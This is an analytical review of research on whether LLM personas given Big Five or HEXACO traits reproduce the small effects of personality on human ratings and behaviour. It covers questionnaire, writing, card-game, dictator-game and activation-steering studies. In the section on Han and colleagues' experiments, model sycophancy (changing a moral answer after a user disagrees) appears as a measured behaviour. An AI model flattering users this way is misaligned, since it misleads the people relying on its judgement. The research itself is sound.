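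The purpose of a rating can also change which traits affect it. In *The Impact of Rater Personality and Purpose of Appraisal on Performance Ratings*, Marmet (2015) analysed real ratings by 138 managers at a consumer products company. No trait had a significant effect overall, but the effects of four, including sociability and emotional adjustment, differed between ratings for development and ratings for administrative decisions. Marmet used the Hogan Personality Inventory, whose scales only partly correspond to the Big Five, so the results can't be applied trait by trait to the Big Five.

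Someone rating an artwork or a chatbot reply doesn't risk upsetting a colleague they have to keep working with. If conflict avoidance explains most of the agreeableness effect, the right effect for a simulated panel of art raters could be close to zero, and a tenth of a point would be too much. A prompt that gives a persona's traits but not who will see the rating or what depends on it omits information that matters about as much as the traits do.

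### Teachers marking essays

Essays are closer to what simulated raters usually rate. In *How Predictable Ratings are* (Esfandiari, 2019), teachers filled in a Big Five questionnaire and marked students' English essays on 13 criteria, each on a five-point scale. None of the five traits significantly predicted their marks.

The simplest reading is that personality hardly matters when a trained person applies a detailed marking scheme to a text. Griffin and Wilson's second year fits this idea. They replaced most of the lectures in the interviewers' training with practice at rating, and in the four interviews that the practice covered, the share of variance due to interviewers fell from 20.2% to 7.0%. With smaller differences between raters there is less for any trait to explain. (They had no control group, so something else may have changed between the years.)

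But a non-significant result doesn't show that the correlation is zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .2, a study needs almost 200 raters, and most of the studies in this section had fewer. Results from students are mixed as well. Esfandiari describes an earlier study in which 126 students rated one another's written work. Agreeable raters were more lenient and less accurate, and conscientious raters were stricter and more accurate. Those students were judging people they knew, whereas Tashchian and Forrester had business students rate a fictitious subordinate and found that agreeableness and conscientiousness did not have the effects the researchers expected.

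### Higher ratings, or different favourites?

Nearly all of these studies test whether a trait raises or lowers a person's ratings overall, so they can miss a trait that changes which items the person prefers. Suppose each standard deviation of openness adds 0.3 to ratings of abstract paintings and subtracts 0.3 from ratings of portraits. In a collection with equal numbers of each, openness would have no correlation with a person's average rating, even though it affected the ratings of every painting. Finding no effect of openness on job ratings is therefore no reason to expect no effect on taste in art.

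Personal preferences of this kind explain much of how raters differ. McNeal cites research on ratings of managers that separated a rater's general leniency from the rater's reactions to particular people, and found that the two contributed about equally. The reactions to particular people don't appear in a rater's average, but they matter most for choosing between items, because general leniency leaves the ranking unchanged.

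There is some evidence that traits also affect which people a rater scores more highly. *Effects of Rater Conscientiousness on Evaluations of Task and Contextual Performance* (2016), a study of 242 co-workers, found that more conscientious raters scored older colleagues higher than younger ones. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which agreeable raters were lenient towards the least effective performers in particular. That would raise the lowest scores and leave the highest unchanged, so an agreeable rater would still rank people correctly but would make the worst performers look nearly average. Randall and Sharples' large correlations are consistent with this, because everyone in their experiment was rating bad work.

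These findings come from people judging other people, and a few scattered interactions are not enough to show what raters with each trait favour. For paintings or chatbot replies, a researcher would need a few hundred people with measured traits to rate the same items, and would have to estimate the effect of each trait separately for each kind of item.

### The right trait effect or the right spread

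These results provide realistic numbers for illustrating the conflict between matching the trait effect and matching the spread. Suppose people's leanings have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a five-point scale, and agreeableness correlates .2 with them, which means it explains 4% of their variance (.2²). The trait effect is then .2 × 0.5, or 0.1 points, about the same as among the estate agents and interviewers.

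Personas that differ only in agreeableness, with the correct trait effect, have a spread of 0.1, one fifth of the human spread of 0.5. Matching the human spread would take a trait effect five times too large. In general, the panel's spread is the human spread multiplied by the correlation, so the trait effect has to be exaggerated by a factor of one divided by the correlation to match it. Using the pooled correlations, that factor is four for agreeableness (.25) and more than eight for extraversion (.12).

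Using all five traits helps, but the panel still varies less than human raters do. If the traits jointly explain 6% to 22% of the variance, as Diaz reports, the panel has 24% to 47% of the human spread, so its differences need to be exaggerated two to four times to match.

A histogram of ratings can easily hide how much a simulated panel exaggerates the effect of personality. Real raters one standard deviation above average in agreeableness would differ from those one standard deviation below by 0.2 points on average, with a lot of overlap between the two groups. In the exaggerated panel, the groups differ by a full point and don't overlap, because everyone with the same agreeableness score has the same leaning. A company using the panel to predict how disagreeable customers would receive a product would greatly overestimate the effect of their disagreeableness.

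The obvious alternative is to keep the trait effect at 0.1 and give each persona a random amount of extra severity or leniency. The random part needs a standard deviation of √(0.5² − 0.1²), or 0.49. This gets both the trait effect and the spread right, and for some purposes it is perfectly sensible, such as working out how many raters a study will need. It makes the match to actual people much worse, however. This table compares the options when each persona stands for a real person whose agreeableness is known exactly:

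| Panel | Trait effect | Spread between raters | Correlation with the real people's leanings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.1 | 0.5 | | |
| No personality, all raters average | 0 | 0 | none | 0.50 |
| Correct trait effect | 0.1 | 0.1 | .20 | 0.49 |
| Trait effect exaggerated fivefold | 0.5 | 0.5 | .20 | 0.63 |
| Correct trait effect plus random leaning | 0.1 | 0.5 | .04 | 0.69 |

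The typical error is the root mean square difference between a persona's leaning and the person's. It is 0.50 when personality is ignored, and knowing someone's agreeableness reduces it only to 0.49. Adding random leanings increases it to 0.69, because a strict person's persona is about as likely to get a generous random leaning as a strict one.

Raising the model's temperature to get more variety adds new random noise to every rating. Over 20 items this noise mostly cancels out, and the spread between the personas' average ratings shrinks to about 0.15. Human leniency is more consistent, and Marmet cites three workplace studies in which it was stable enough for the researchers to call it a lasting characteristic of the rater. Among the estate agents, people who were lenient towards colleagues were also lenient towards themselves, with a correlation of .55. Controlling for any one of the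 Big Five hardly changed this correlation, so no single trait explains most of it.

Random numbers are also unrelated to what is being rated. A student may mark a piece of feedback down because it uses a term from a lesson they missed, and others who missed the lesson will do the same. A teacher could learn from their low ratings what to fix. Adding noise to a panel's ratings can produce just as many low ratings, but they fall on feedback at random, regardless of its content.

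## Studies in which personas answer questionnaires or write text

Real raters who differ by one standard deviation in agreeableness differ by only about a tenth of a point in their ratings. Few researchers have tested whether personas reproduce an effect that small. Most have run the easier test of whether a persona's questionnaire answers or writing match the personality its prompt describes.

### Early successes with invented personalities

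In 2023, Serapio-García and colleagues showed that prompts could shift a model's questionnaire scores in small steps. They combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to describe nine levels of each trait, then gave each persona a 300-item questionnaire. When they changed one trait at a time, the scores followed the prompted level closely in eleven of twelve models, with average rank correlations of at least .80. In Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, going from the lowest level to the highest moved the typical score by 3.67 points out of a maximum of 4. Setting all five traits at once worked less well, but in the two best models each trait's score still moved by at least 2.5 points on average.

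The researchers also had four models write social media updates as 2,250 personas, and used a separate program to estimate each persona's traits from the text. The personas' questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at .67 on average. The same kind of comparison in people gives about .38.

Serapio-García and colleagues count the .67 correlation between Flan-PaLM's personality and its posts as exceeding the human standard. A correlation that strong is useful to a designer who wants a recognisably cheerful chatbot, but it is too high for a simulation of people, whose posts reveal their personality less clearly. When the prompt called for extreme neuroticism, Flan-PaLM's posts were full of words like "hate", "depressed" and "nervous", whereas anxious people also post about everyday subjects such as football and lunch.

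The trait levels set in the prompts correlated with the estimates from the text at .68 to .82, depending on the model. Correlations this high are easier to get from personas than from people, because the prompts covered all nine levels equally, while most people are near the middle. Doubling the spread of a group's trait scores raises a correlation of .38 to about .63, even when the trait has the same effect on each person's writing.

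In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 320 characters, each given one of two settings for every trait (for example, "introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, emotionally stable, and open to experience"). On a 44-item questionnaire, the characters' scores differed strongly in the expected direction on all five traits. Each character also wrote an 800-word personal story without mentioning its traits, and people tried to guess the traits from GPT-4's stories. For some traits they were right up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link between assigned and guessed traits was strongest for extraversion. Accuracy fell when the readers knew that an AI had written the stories.

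So people can notice the traits in the text. But an experiment with two settings can't show whether a slightly introverted character writes like a slightly introverted person, and most people are near the middle of any trait.

### Playing real people

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, gave GPT-4 the Big Five profiles of real people and had it answer a personality questionnaire as each of them. GPT-4's scores agreed very closely with the people's own, but its role-playing became less robust as the roles became more complex.

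That is not very surprising, since the prompt included the profile. GPT-4's answers were also too consistent, which is more informative. Its answers to items for the same trait agreed with one another more than people's answers did, and the five traits separated more cleanly in a factor analysis. For example, a persona with a high extraversion score tends to say that it talks a lot and likes parties, while a real extravert may talk a lot and still hate parties.

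*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when models imitated a wide range of personas on a Big Five questionnaire, their answers did not separate into the five factors found in human answers. This looks like the opposite of factors that separate too cleanly, and the prompts may explain the difference. A model given five separate trait scores can return five separate sets of answers, so the clean factors could come from the prompt and not from anything the model has learned about people.

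In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) gave GPT-4-turbo no trait scores. They had it answer a ten-item questionnaire 150 times as an Italian university student, and another 150 times as students of a particular age, gender, subject, housing situation and working status. Within both simulated groups, the students were more alike than 111 real students, and they were also more agreeable, extraverted and open. Adding the individual descriptions made the answers more varied but did not make the traits correlate as they do in people. The similarity between the simulated and real sets of correlations was low in both cases, at .37 without the descriptions and .08 with them. The drop could be chance, because five traits have only ten correlations among them.

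Researchers can also have the model infer the profile from a person's writing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) had four models read Facebook users' posts and then answer a 60-item questionnaire as those users. The answers were not consistently closer to the users' own than when the models had no text. For users with very high or very low scores, the models often stayed near the middle of the scale, or did well at one end and badly at the other. When the researchers replaced the posts with the users' actual trait scores, GPT-4 expressed the profile most clearly, especially extraversion and neuroticism. A model can evidently express a profile stated in the prompt even when it cannot infer that profile from someone's writing.

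Longer extracts from the posts did not reliably reduce the error either. This result fits poorly with the claim in the subtitle of *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that a more detailed and realistic persona profile "is all you need". The two do not quite conflict, though, because a collection of Facebook posts is not a profile, and much of what people post has little to do with their personality.

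### Predicting answers to other questionnaires

A harder test is to ask the persona about things its prompt doesn't mention. *From Five Dimensions to Many* used data from 816 people in China. Models used each person's answers to 20 Big Five questions to predict how that person would answer nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, coping, self-compassion and risk.

The main result is that the correlations between scales in the simulated answers closely matched those in the human answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the human correlations accounted for 92% of the variation in the simulated ones. But the simulated correlations were too strong for every model, by a factor of 1.42 for Gemini.

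Predictions for individual people were much less accurate. When five models were given only people's Big Five answers, their predicted scores correlated with people's real scores at .37 to .44 on average, which corresponds to roughly 14% to 20% of the variance between people.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that stress depends partly on two unrelated traits and mostly on other things, with everything in standard deviations:

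stress = 0.5 × neuroticism − 0.3 × conscientiousness + everything else

If a model is given only the two traits, its best answer for each person is 0.5 × neuroticism − 0.3 × conscientiousness.

| | Among people | In the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stress with neuroticism | .50 | .86 |
| Correlation of stress with conscientiousness | −.30 | −.51 |
| Change in stress for each standard deviation of neuroticism | 0.5 | 0.5 |
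| Correlation between simulated and real stress | | .58 |

The model reproduces the pattern of correlations perfectly, but it makes every correlation 1.7 times too strong and misses two-thirds of the differences between people. Both errors occur because the prompt leaves out other influences on people's answers. The model can't predict the differences those influences cause, and their absence means they don't weaken the simulated correlations.

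The trait effect in this example is exactly right, so correlations that are too strong do not prove that personas exaggerate the effect of a trait. Correlations of the right strength would not prove that the effect is accurate either.

*From Five Dimensions to Many* suggests instead that the models exaggerate correlations because they filter out noise. People misread questions or answer carelessly, which weakens the correlations between their scores. The simulated answers were more consistent, with an average reliability of .87 against .75 for the people, and correcting the human correlations for measurement error brought the exaggeration down to a factor of about 1. Noise probably explains part of the exaggeration. But in the same study, a plain linear regression, which has no built-in knowledge of psychology, exaggerated the correlations by a factor of 1.55, and the exaggeration shrank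 as the researchers added noise to its predictions. Regression exaggerates correlations for the reason given in the invented example.

The researchers also found that the models that exaggerated correlations the most predicted people best, and they take this as a sign that exaggeration is part of how the models succeed. But both results could also occur because those models' answers vary less at random, since random variation weakens correlations and makes predictions worse.

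Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires. They gave fourteen models a student's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict the answers to the other six, repeating this for each of the seven. Measurement error did not fully explain the larger models' inflated correlations, which were still 1.19 to 1.39 times as strong as the students' after correcting for it. The smallest models' correlations were only about half as strong as the students'. A researcher who switches to a smaller, cheaper model may therefore go from overstating the correlations to understating them.

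The reasoning that some models write out before answering may help explain why simulated people are so regular. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, models typically turned the 20 answers into a short character sketch, such as one of a sensitive person prone to worry, and answered from that. The sketch alone predicted people's scores nearly as well as the original answers did, at about .35 to .40. Other models then read the reasoning and noted which of the 20 answers it relied on. The emphasis on each trait was almost the same as in a regression fitted to the real data, with a correlation of .98, but the correlation for individual answers was only .21. The models took neuroticism into account but treated the statements about it as more or less interchangeable, and so lost the differences between anxious people.

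Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, measured the effect of adding Big Five scores to a persona. GPT-4o answered for 177 people on 91 psychological constructs, either with only their demographic details or with their Big Five scores as well. Without the scores, the personas were much too alike. Adding the scores greatly reduced this problem but only slightly improved the match to individual people. The errors shrank mainly when Stojanov averaged several runs of each persona.

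### Does the model have a personality of its own?

In all these studies, the model plays a persona. Other researchers give questionnaires to models without a persona to find out what personality, if any, the model itself has. Their results don't settle how well a model can play a persona.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 language models from 49 families in *Personality Without Persons?*. They found that questionnaire items written for people did not suit the models, although reworded items could. (One item in a widely used questionnaire is about loving large parties.) Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The five factors found in humans did not appear, because four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of .92 or higher.

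The merging is not very surprising with so little variation. Zierahn and colleagues also compared models before and after alignment training, which teaches them to behave acceptably, and found signs that it moves scores towards socially desirable traits. If models differ mainly in how thoroughly they have learned to give socially desirable answers, those that give more of these answers on one trait will also give more on others. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, which is another sign that their scores don't mean what they would mean in people. *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), an earlier paper by Zierahn's team, assesses models' test responses against six defining characteristics of personality and concludes that the responses fully meet none of them.

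A model with no stable personality might still role-play well, just as a calm actor can play a nervous student. But its default traits matter because they can limit how well it plays a persona, as Cho and Cheong suspected of Alpaca-7B's low neuroticism.

### The same traits in different tasks

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, show both the pull of the default and the influence of the task. They made 500 chatbots from GPT-4o, each with one trait set extremely high or extremely low, and gave each one of five jobs. Each chatbot then talked with one person, who rated its personality on a scale from 1 to 5. This table shows how much higher people rated the "high" chatbots than the "low" ones on the trait in question:

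| Trait | Job interview | Public service | Social support | Travel planning | Guided learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2.63 | 1.77 | 2.67 |
| Extraversion | 0.30 | 1.44 | 0.43 | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.40 | 1.14 | −0.04 | 1.40 | 0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| Openness | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Each figure compares ten chatbots with ten others, so differences of a few tenths mean little. Agreeableness was obvious in every job. Conscientiousness was visible in travel planning and public service but not in teaching or social support, perhaps because a chatbot that is consoling someone has few chances to be disorganised. Chatbots prompted to be extremely neurotic received mean neuroticism ratings of only 2.3 to 3.1, which means people saw them as about average at most.

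The chatbots' own scores on three different questionnaires correlated with one another at .85 on average, which would normally count as good convergent validity. But these scores correlated with users' ratings of the chatbots at .58 for agreeableness and below .5 for every other trait, and in social support the correlation for conscientiousness was negative. Some of the disagreement must come from the users, since only one user rated each chatbot, on a 15-item form, and two users would not have agreed perfectly either.

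Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, found a similar gap between self-reports and behaviour in 100 GPT-4o agents. The agents' self-reports correlated with their assigned traits at .93 to .97. A small group of people then rated the agents' personalities from their conversations. The self-reports correlated with these ratings at .79 for extraversion, but only .22 for neuroticism and −.25 for openness. Huang and Hadfi conclude that self-reports mainly reflect the prompt rather than the agent's behaviour.

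Other GPT-4o agents also talked with each agent and rated it. Their neuroticism ratings matched the assigned levels well (.86) but agreed much less with the human ratings (.42). Models are apparently better than people at detecting the neuroticism that other models act out.

The difficulty with the chatbots in Zou's study also applies to simulated raters. Scoring an essay from 1 to 5 is a narrower task than any of the five jobs, so a trait has less room to show. A persona that seems clearly extraverted while planning a holiday might rate essays exactly as an introverted one does. That could be correct, since nobody knows whether extraverted and introverted people rate essays differently.

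### When the prompt gives away the answers

Self-reports match the assigned traits almost perfectly because the prompt and the test often share vocabulary. Serapio-García and colleagues matched the adjectives in their prompts to the narrower traits that their main questionnaire measures. The adjectives included "cooperative" and "uncooperative", and one statement for the models to rate was "I value cooperation over competition", which a model could rate correctly just by matching related words.

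The best reply to this objection comes from predicting answers on other subjects. *From Five Dimensions to Many* tested the objection directly with a predictor that relied only on how similar in meaning the Big Five statements were to the new items. The predictor's correlations fitted the human pattern with an R² of .52, compared with .92 for Gemini. Similarity of meaning therefore accounts for a surprisingly large part of the human pattern, but the models clearly used more than that.

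Hsu and colleagues add some support. In a check with 50 students, the simulated pattern matched the human one no less closely when they removed the questionnaires' names from the prompt, so the model was not just using a name to reproduce what its training text said about that scale. They also found that, in the larger instruction-trained models, related psychological traits had related patterns of activation. Controlling for similar wording in the items barely changed this result. They note that they have not shown that the models use these patterns when answering.

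Paraphrasing therefore doesn't fully explain what models can do. Their output reflects a good deal about which traits go together, beyond what they could infer from synonyms. But the new questionnaires were fairly similar to the old one. "You have frequent mood swings" is already a strong predictor of a score on an anxiety scale, and the training data probably includes decades of published research on how such scales correlate. Much less research exists on how anxious people rate biology feedback.

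The answers in these studies were also all about the persona itself, whereas a rating is about something else. A model could get every questionnaire score right and still be wrong about whether nervousness raises or lowers a rating. Experiments that look beyond questionnaires give reason to doubt that correct scores lead to realistic ratings, because they find that persona prompts change what models report about themselves more than what they do.

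## Experiments that compare assigned traits with behaviour

A persona can answer a personality questionnaire in line with its assigned traits and still behave like personas with different traits. To test for this, researchers give the model tasks such as gambling on cards or sharing money, and check whether its choices vary with its traits as people's choices do. Few of these tasks involve rating anything, but they are closer to rating than another questionnaire is.

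### Four tasks and what people's traits predict

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted four psychological tasks for language models. The honesty task gives two scores, so there are five measures of behaviour. From earlier research they worked out which way each trait should push each measure in people:

| Measure | What the model does | Higher in people with more | Lower in people with more |
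|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card costs points and ends the game | openness, extraversion | conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Social bias | assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to "Black" or "White" | extraversion, neuroticism | openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Honesty: overconfidence | answers a factual question and says how sure it is | extraversion, neuroticism | openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness |
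| Honesty: inconsistency | says again how sure it is of the same answer | neuroticism | openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness |
| Sycophancy | answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after the user takes the opposite view | extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | openness |

They also measured self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals, which is closely related to conscientiousness.

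No people took part, so the human benchmark consists only of predictions, based on earlier research, about whether a trait increases or decreases a behaviour. Some of that research concerns quite different situations. For sycophancy, several of the cited studies are about how applicants present themselves in job interviews. An agreeable applicant who flatters an interviewer might not change their mind about a moral dilemma, so when a model departs from the prediction, the prediction may be wrong.

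### Models without a persona

Much of Han and colleagues' evidence concerns the traits models report by default, without an assigned persona. These traits come partly from post-training, the stage that includes alignment training. The researchers compared six small models before and after post-training. Afterwards, the models' answers varied less from run to run on every Big Five trait except agreeableness, and the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. The paper reports these last three changes as about 1.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, but the figures are coefficients from a regression that predicts whether a model has had post-training, so they establish the direction of the changes but not their size.

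Han and colleagues then tested whether default traits predict behaviour in twelve post-trained models. They ran each model 27 times, varying the temperature and using generic system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant". An association was in the human direction if, for example, a model turned over more cards in the runs where it reported more extraversion. About 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant ones were in the human direction, close to the 50% expected by chance.

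The results for agreeableness and sycophancy illustrate how much the models differed. More agreeable runs were more sycophantic in the large models, as the researchers expected people to be, but less sycophantic in the small models. Both results were statistically significant, but there was no clear effect across all twelve models.

The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, matched the human direction in 23 of the 28 associations that had a clear prediction (82%), much better than the other models. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but neither could be distinguished from chance. A fair coin gives 23 or more heads in 28 tosses only about once in 2,000 attempts, so Qwen's result is probably not luck, even as the best of twelve. However, a model's traits tend to vary together, so the 28 results are not independent and the odds are less impressive than they look.

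*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested this again under easier conditions. Eleven models, including the large Qwen, filled in the questionnaire and did the task in one conversation, where they could see their own answers. Only 3 of 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and only one of those 3 went in the same direction as in humans.

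Weak effects in people cannot fully explain this. The researchers note that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviour rarely exceed .20 in people, and each combination had about 54 observations. If the true correlation had been .20 for every combination, about 27 of the 88 would have reached significance. With a true correlation of .10, about nine would have.

Questions about specific intentions worked better. Statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" correlated with behaviour at .40 on average in three of the four tasks, a typical correlation for people. Most of the models lost this consistency when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Qwen's average correlation, which also included the social bias task, dropped from .72 to −.14. If a persona completes a questionnaire and then rates items in the same conversation, the ratings may therefore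 reflect how consistent the model is with what it has just written.

None of this is strong evidence about simulated raters. Without a persona, runs differ mainly because of randomness and trivial changes in the prompt, and there is no strong reason to expect chance variation in questionnaire answers to predict chance variation in card games. In a panel of personas, however, a researcher has deliberately assigned the differences.

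### Telling a model to be agreeable

Han and colleagues' persona experiment is more relevant. They told the twelve models to be agreeable, for example with "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and gave them the questionnaire and the sycophancy task again. They also told the models to be disciplined and focused, and gave them the card game again.

The agreeable persona clearly affected questionnaire responses (β = 3.95, p < .001) but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (β = 0.03, p = 0.67). The disciplined persona raised self-reported self-regulation but did not reliably change how many cards the models turned over.

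These coefficients come from regressions that use a run's scores to predict whether it had the persona, so they are not trait effects. Each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the run had the agreeable persona by e^3.95, or about 52. Each additional standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by e^0.03, or 1.03, so someone who saw only the answers to the moral dilemmas could not have told which runs had the persona.

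The result also depended on the wording of the prompt. Across three styles of prompt, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so the persona raised sycophancy by at most about a third of a standard deviation. The largest coefficient was highly significant. If the prompt raises agreeableness by two standard deviations, and agreeableness correlates with sycophancy at .15 in people, a realistic effect would be 0.3 standard deviations. One style of prompt may have produced a realistic effect while another produced none.

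The experiment did not test a disagreeable persona. It compared agreeable personas with default models, which post-training had already made agreeable, so their agreeableness may have had little room to increase. A panel of raters needs people from both ends of the trait, and a prompt calling the model cold and quarrelsome might have changed its behaviour much more. The experiment shows convincingly that a persona prompt can greatly change how a model describes itself while leaving its behaviour almost unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the change in behaviour is smaller than it would be in people.

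Longer character descriptions do not necessarily help. Kocielnik and colleagues gave their models thirty characters from PersonaHub, a public collection of persona descriptions. The characters usually made a model's reported intentions more stable across conversations, but they did not restore a lost link between intentions and behaviour in any of the eleven models. The characters had no assigned trait scores, so the experiment could not measure a trait effect.

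A stronger design gives people and personas the same task. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compares recorded disputes between people whose Big Five scores are known with disputes between models given the same profiles and scenarios. It concludes that its results challenge the assumption that such models can reliably stand in for people. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) uses a similar design to compare language, anger and negotiating strategy. Arguing is quite different from rating, but differences between the models and the people in these studies can't be explained by predictions based on a different situation.

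### Altering the model's activations

Other researchers have had more success by changing the model's activations instead of its prompt. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found neurons that were more active in text typical of one end of a trait, then amplified or suppressed them. They tested the altered models on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Research on people predicts, for example, that openness goes with better performance and neuroticism with worse.

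In 14 of 19 comparisons between the high and low ends of a trait, the difference was in the predicted direction. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce 14 or more about 3% of the time (one-sided sign test).

However, it is doubtful that these results are independent. On one set of reasoning problems, all ten settings, high and low, made the models less accurate, and low extraversion reduced accuracy by 39.5 points. Low settings generally harmed reasoning more than high ones. If this is simply because suppressing these neurons does more harm to the model than activating them, then openness, conscientiousness and extraversion will all appear to help across benchmarks, and a single cause will look like many separate successes. On the instruction-following benchmark, all ten settings improved accuracy, by 11 to 15 points. Much of that change must come from the intervention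 itself, since accuracy improved whether extraversion was raised or lowered.

The breakdown by trait is also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues report that openness matched the human direction on 7 of 8 benchmarks, although they used six, and that conscientiousness matched at the same rate of 87.5%. Those two traits would account for all 14 matches, leaving none for neuroticism, which they say matched 57% of the time.

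Even if the count is right, the experiment measured accuracy on questions with correct answers. The effect of lower openness on how many maths problems a model solves is weak evidence of how it would rate an abstract painting.

### Sharing $100

The dictator game is closer to a matter of judgement. A player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone else. In *Interpolative Decoding*, Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) had a model play it with a coworker as the recipient. They used three traits from HEXACO, a six-trait framework related to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility.

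For each trait they wrote one prompt describing a person at the high end and another describing a person at the low end. As the model wrote its answer, they combined its predictions for the next word under the two prompts:

combined prediction = prediction under high prompt + λ × (prediction under high prompt − prediction under low prompt)

They converted the result back into probabilities, then had the model pick a word and continue. Raising λ exaggerates the difference between the high and low prompts, and a strongly negative λ reverses it. They varied λ from −30 to 30, so they could adjust the strength of each trait without writing a new prompt for every level.

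The amount given away correlated with the assigned trait level at .74 for honesty-humility, .49 for agreeableness and −.03 for emotionality, which is roughly the HEXACO counterpart of neuroticism. Studies of people also find that honesty-humility matters most, agreeableness less, and emotionality hardly at all. Three traits would fall into this order by chance one time in six, but the absence of an effect for emotionality is encouraging, because a method that exaggerated the effect of every trait would probably have produced one.

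The prompts made honesty-humility an easy case. One high-end sentence, "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain", comes close to telling the model to share. The sizes of these effects also can't be compared with those in people, because nobody knows how many standard deviations of honesty-humility separate a λ of 10 from a λ of 20.

### Giving advice in everyday situations

*From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) compares prompting with two ways of changing activations, all in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the benchmark, someone describes a situation and asks for advice, for example whether to text a friend to apologise. The model explains its reasoning and picks one of several replies, some typical of people high in a trait and others of people low in it.

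Their own method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many distinct features. They chose one feature per trait and turned it up or down. The alternatives were a persona prompt and a more standard method that shifts the activations by the average difference between high-trait and low-trait text. This table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose high-trait replies on the high setting than on the low one:

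| Trait | Persona prompt | One feature | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 21 | 3 | 26 |
| Conscientiousness | 4 | 7 | −5 |
| Extraversion | 36 | 26 | 15 |
| Agreeableness | 15 | 16 | 39 |
| Neuroticism | 9 | 34 | 80 |

The figures of 80 for neuroticism and 15 for extraversion are both misleading. With the average-difference method set to high neuroticism, the model repeated itself endlessly, and only 14% of its answers were usable. For extraversion, even the high setting made the model choose extraverted replies less often than it did with no intervention.

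The other two methods left nearly all answers usable but gave different results about which traits matter. With prompts, openness appeared to affect the model's advice about twice as much as neuroticism, while with features, neuroticism appeared to matter more than ten times as much as openness. The model and the questions were the same, so the results depend on the method as well as the trait. Nobody can tell which result is more realistic without people's answers to the same questions.

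Zhang and colleagues also tested their altered model on social scripts that measure interpersonal abilities. Raising conscientiousness from low to high increased the model's teamwork score from 43% to 63%, and raising neuroticism from low to high reduced its trust score from 63% to 46%. They describe the overall pattern as consistent with research on people.

That is fair for many of the results, but the benchmark consists of published findings described in words, which leaves plenty of room for interpretation. High neuroticism also raised the score for social warmth, and high extraversion lowered the score for conversational skill. Some differences rest on very few questions. For example, agreeableness reduced the score for organisational skill from 64% to 45%, which fits a drop from seven to five correct answers out of eleven.

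### Life stories based on real people

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) had a much better human benchmark because it used real conversations by the people its personas represented. These 290 people had completed the HEXACO questionnaire and several other scales. One model turned each person's scores into a description of about 1,000 words, and a second model used the description to answer a 24-part interview about the persona's life. A third model, which saw only this life story, then filled in the questionnaire for the person in it. Its scores correlated with the real people's at .75 on average, which is about 85% of the correlation between people's scores when they take the test twice.

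That result is impressive, but like other tests of whether personality is visible in text, it doesn't show that people with those scores talk or act that way. A more informative comparison used 248 of the participants, who had each had at least three short conversations with others in the study. Models coded ten features, such as warmth, dominance and vulnerability, in the personas' life stories and the participants' conversations. For nine of the ten, people who showed more of the feature in conversation tended to have personas whose stories showed more of it. The correlations averaged .18, which is about 3% of the variance, though a life story and a three-minute conversation would not match closely even if the same person produced both.

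Part of the agreement may come from the biographical facts in the persona descriptions rather than from the trait scores. These facts were taken from transcripts of the participants' conversations, and a person who talks about a bereavement or a promotion will probably sound different from one who doesn't. A control experiment could separate the two influences by shuffling the trait scores among personas while keeping each persona's own biography.

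Without a persona, leading models appeared almost perfectly honest and conscientious, and hardly emotional. In the main set-up, this default would have raised honesty-humility scores by 1.78 points on a five-point scale. The persona descriptions lowered them by 1.41 points, which left the characters' scores 0.37 points too high. A panel of raters simulated this way could have too few difficult people even if the trait scores in its prompts were realistic.

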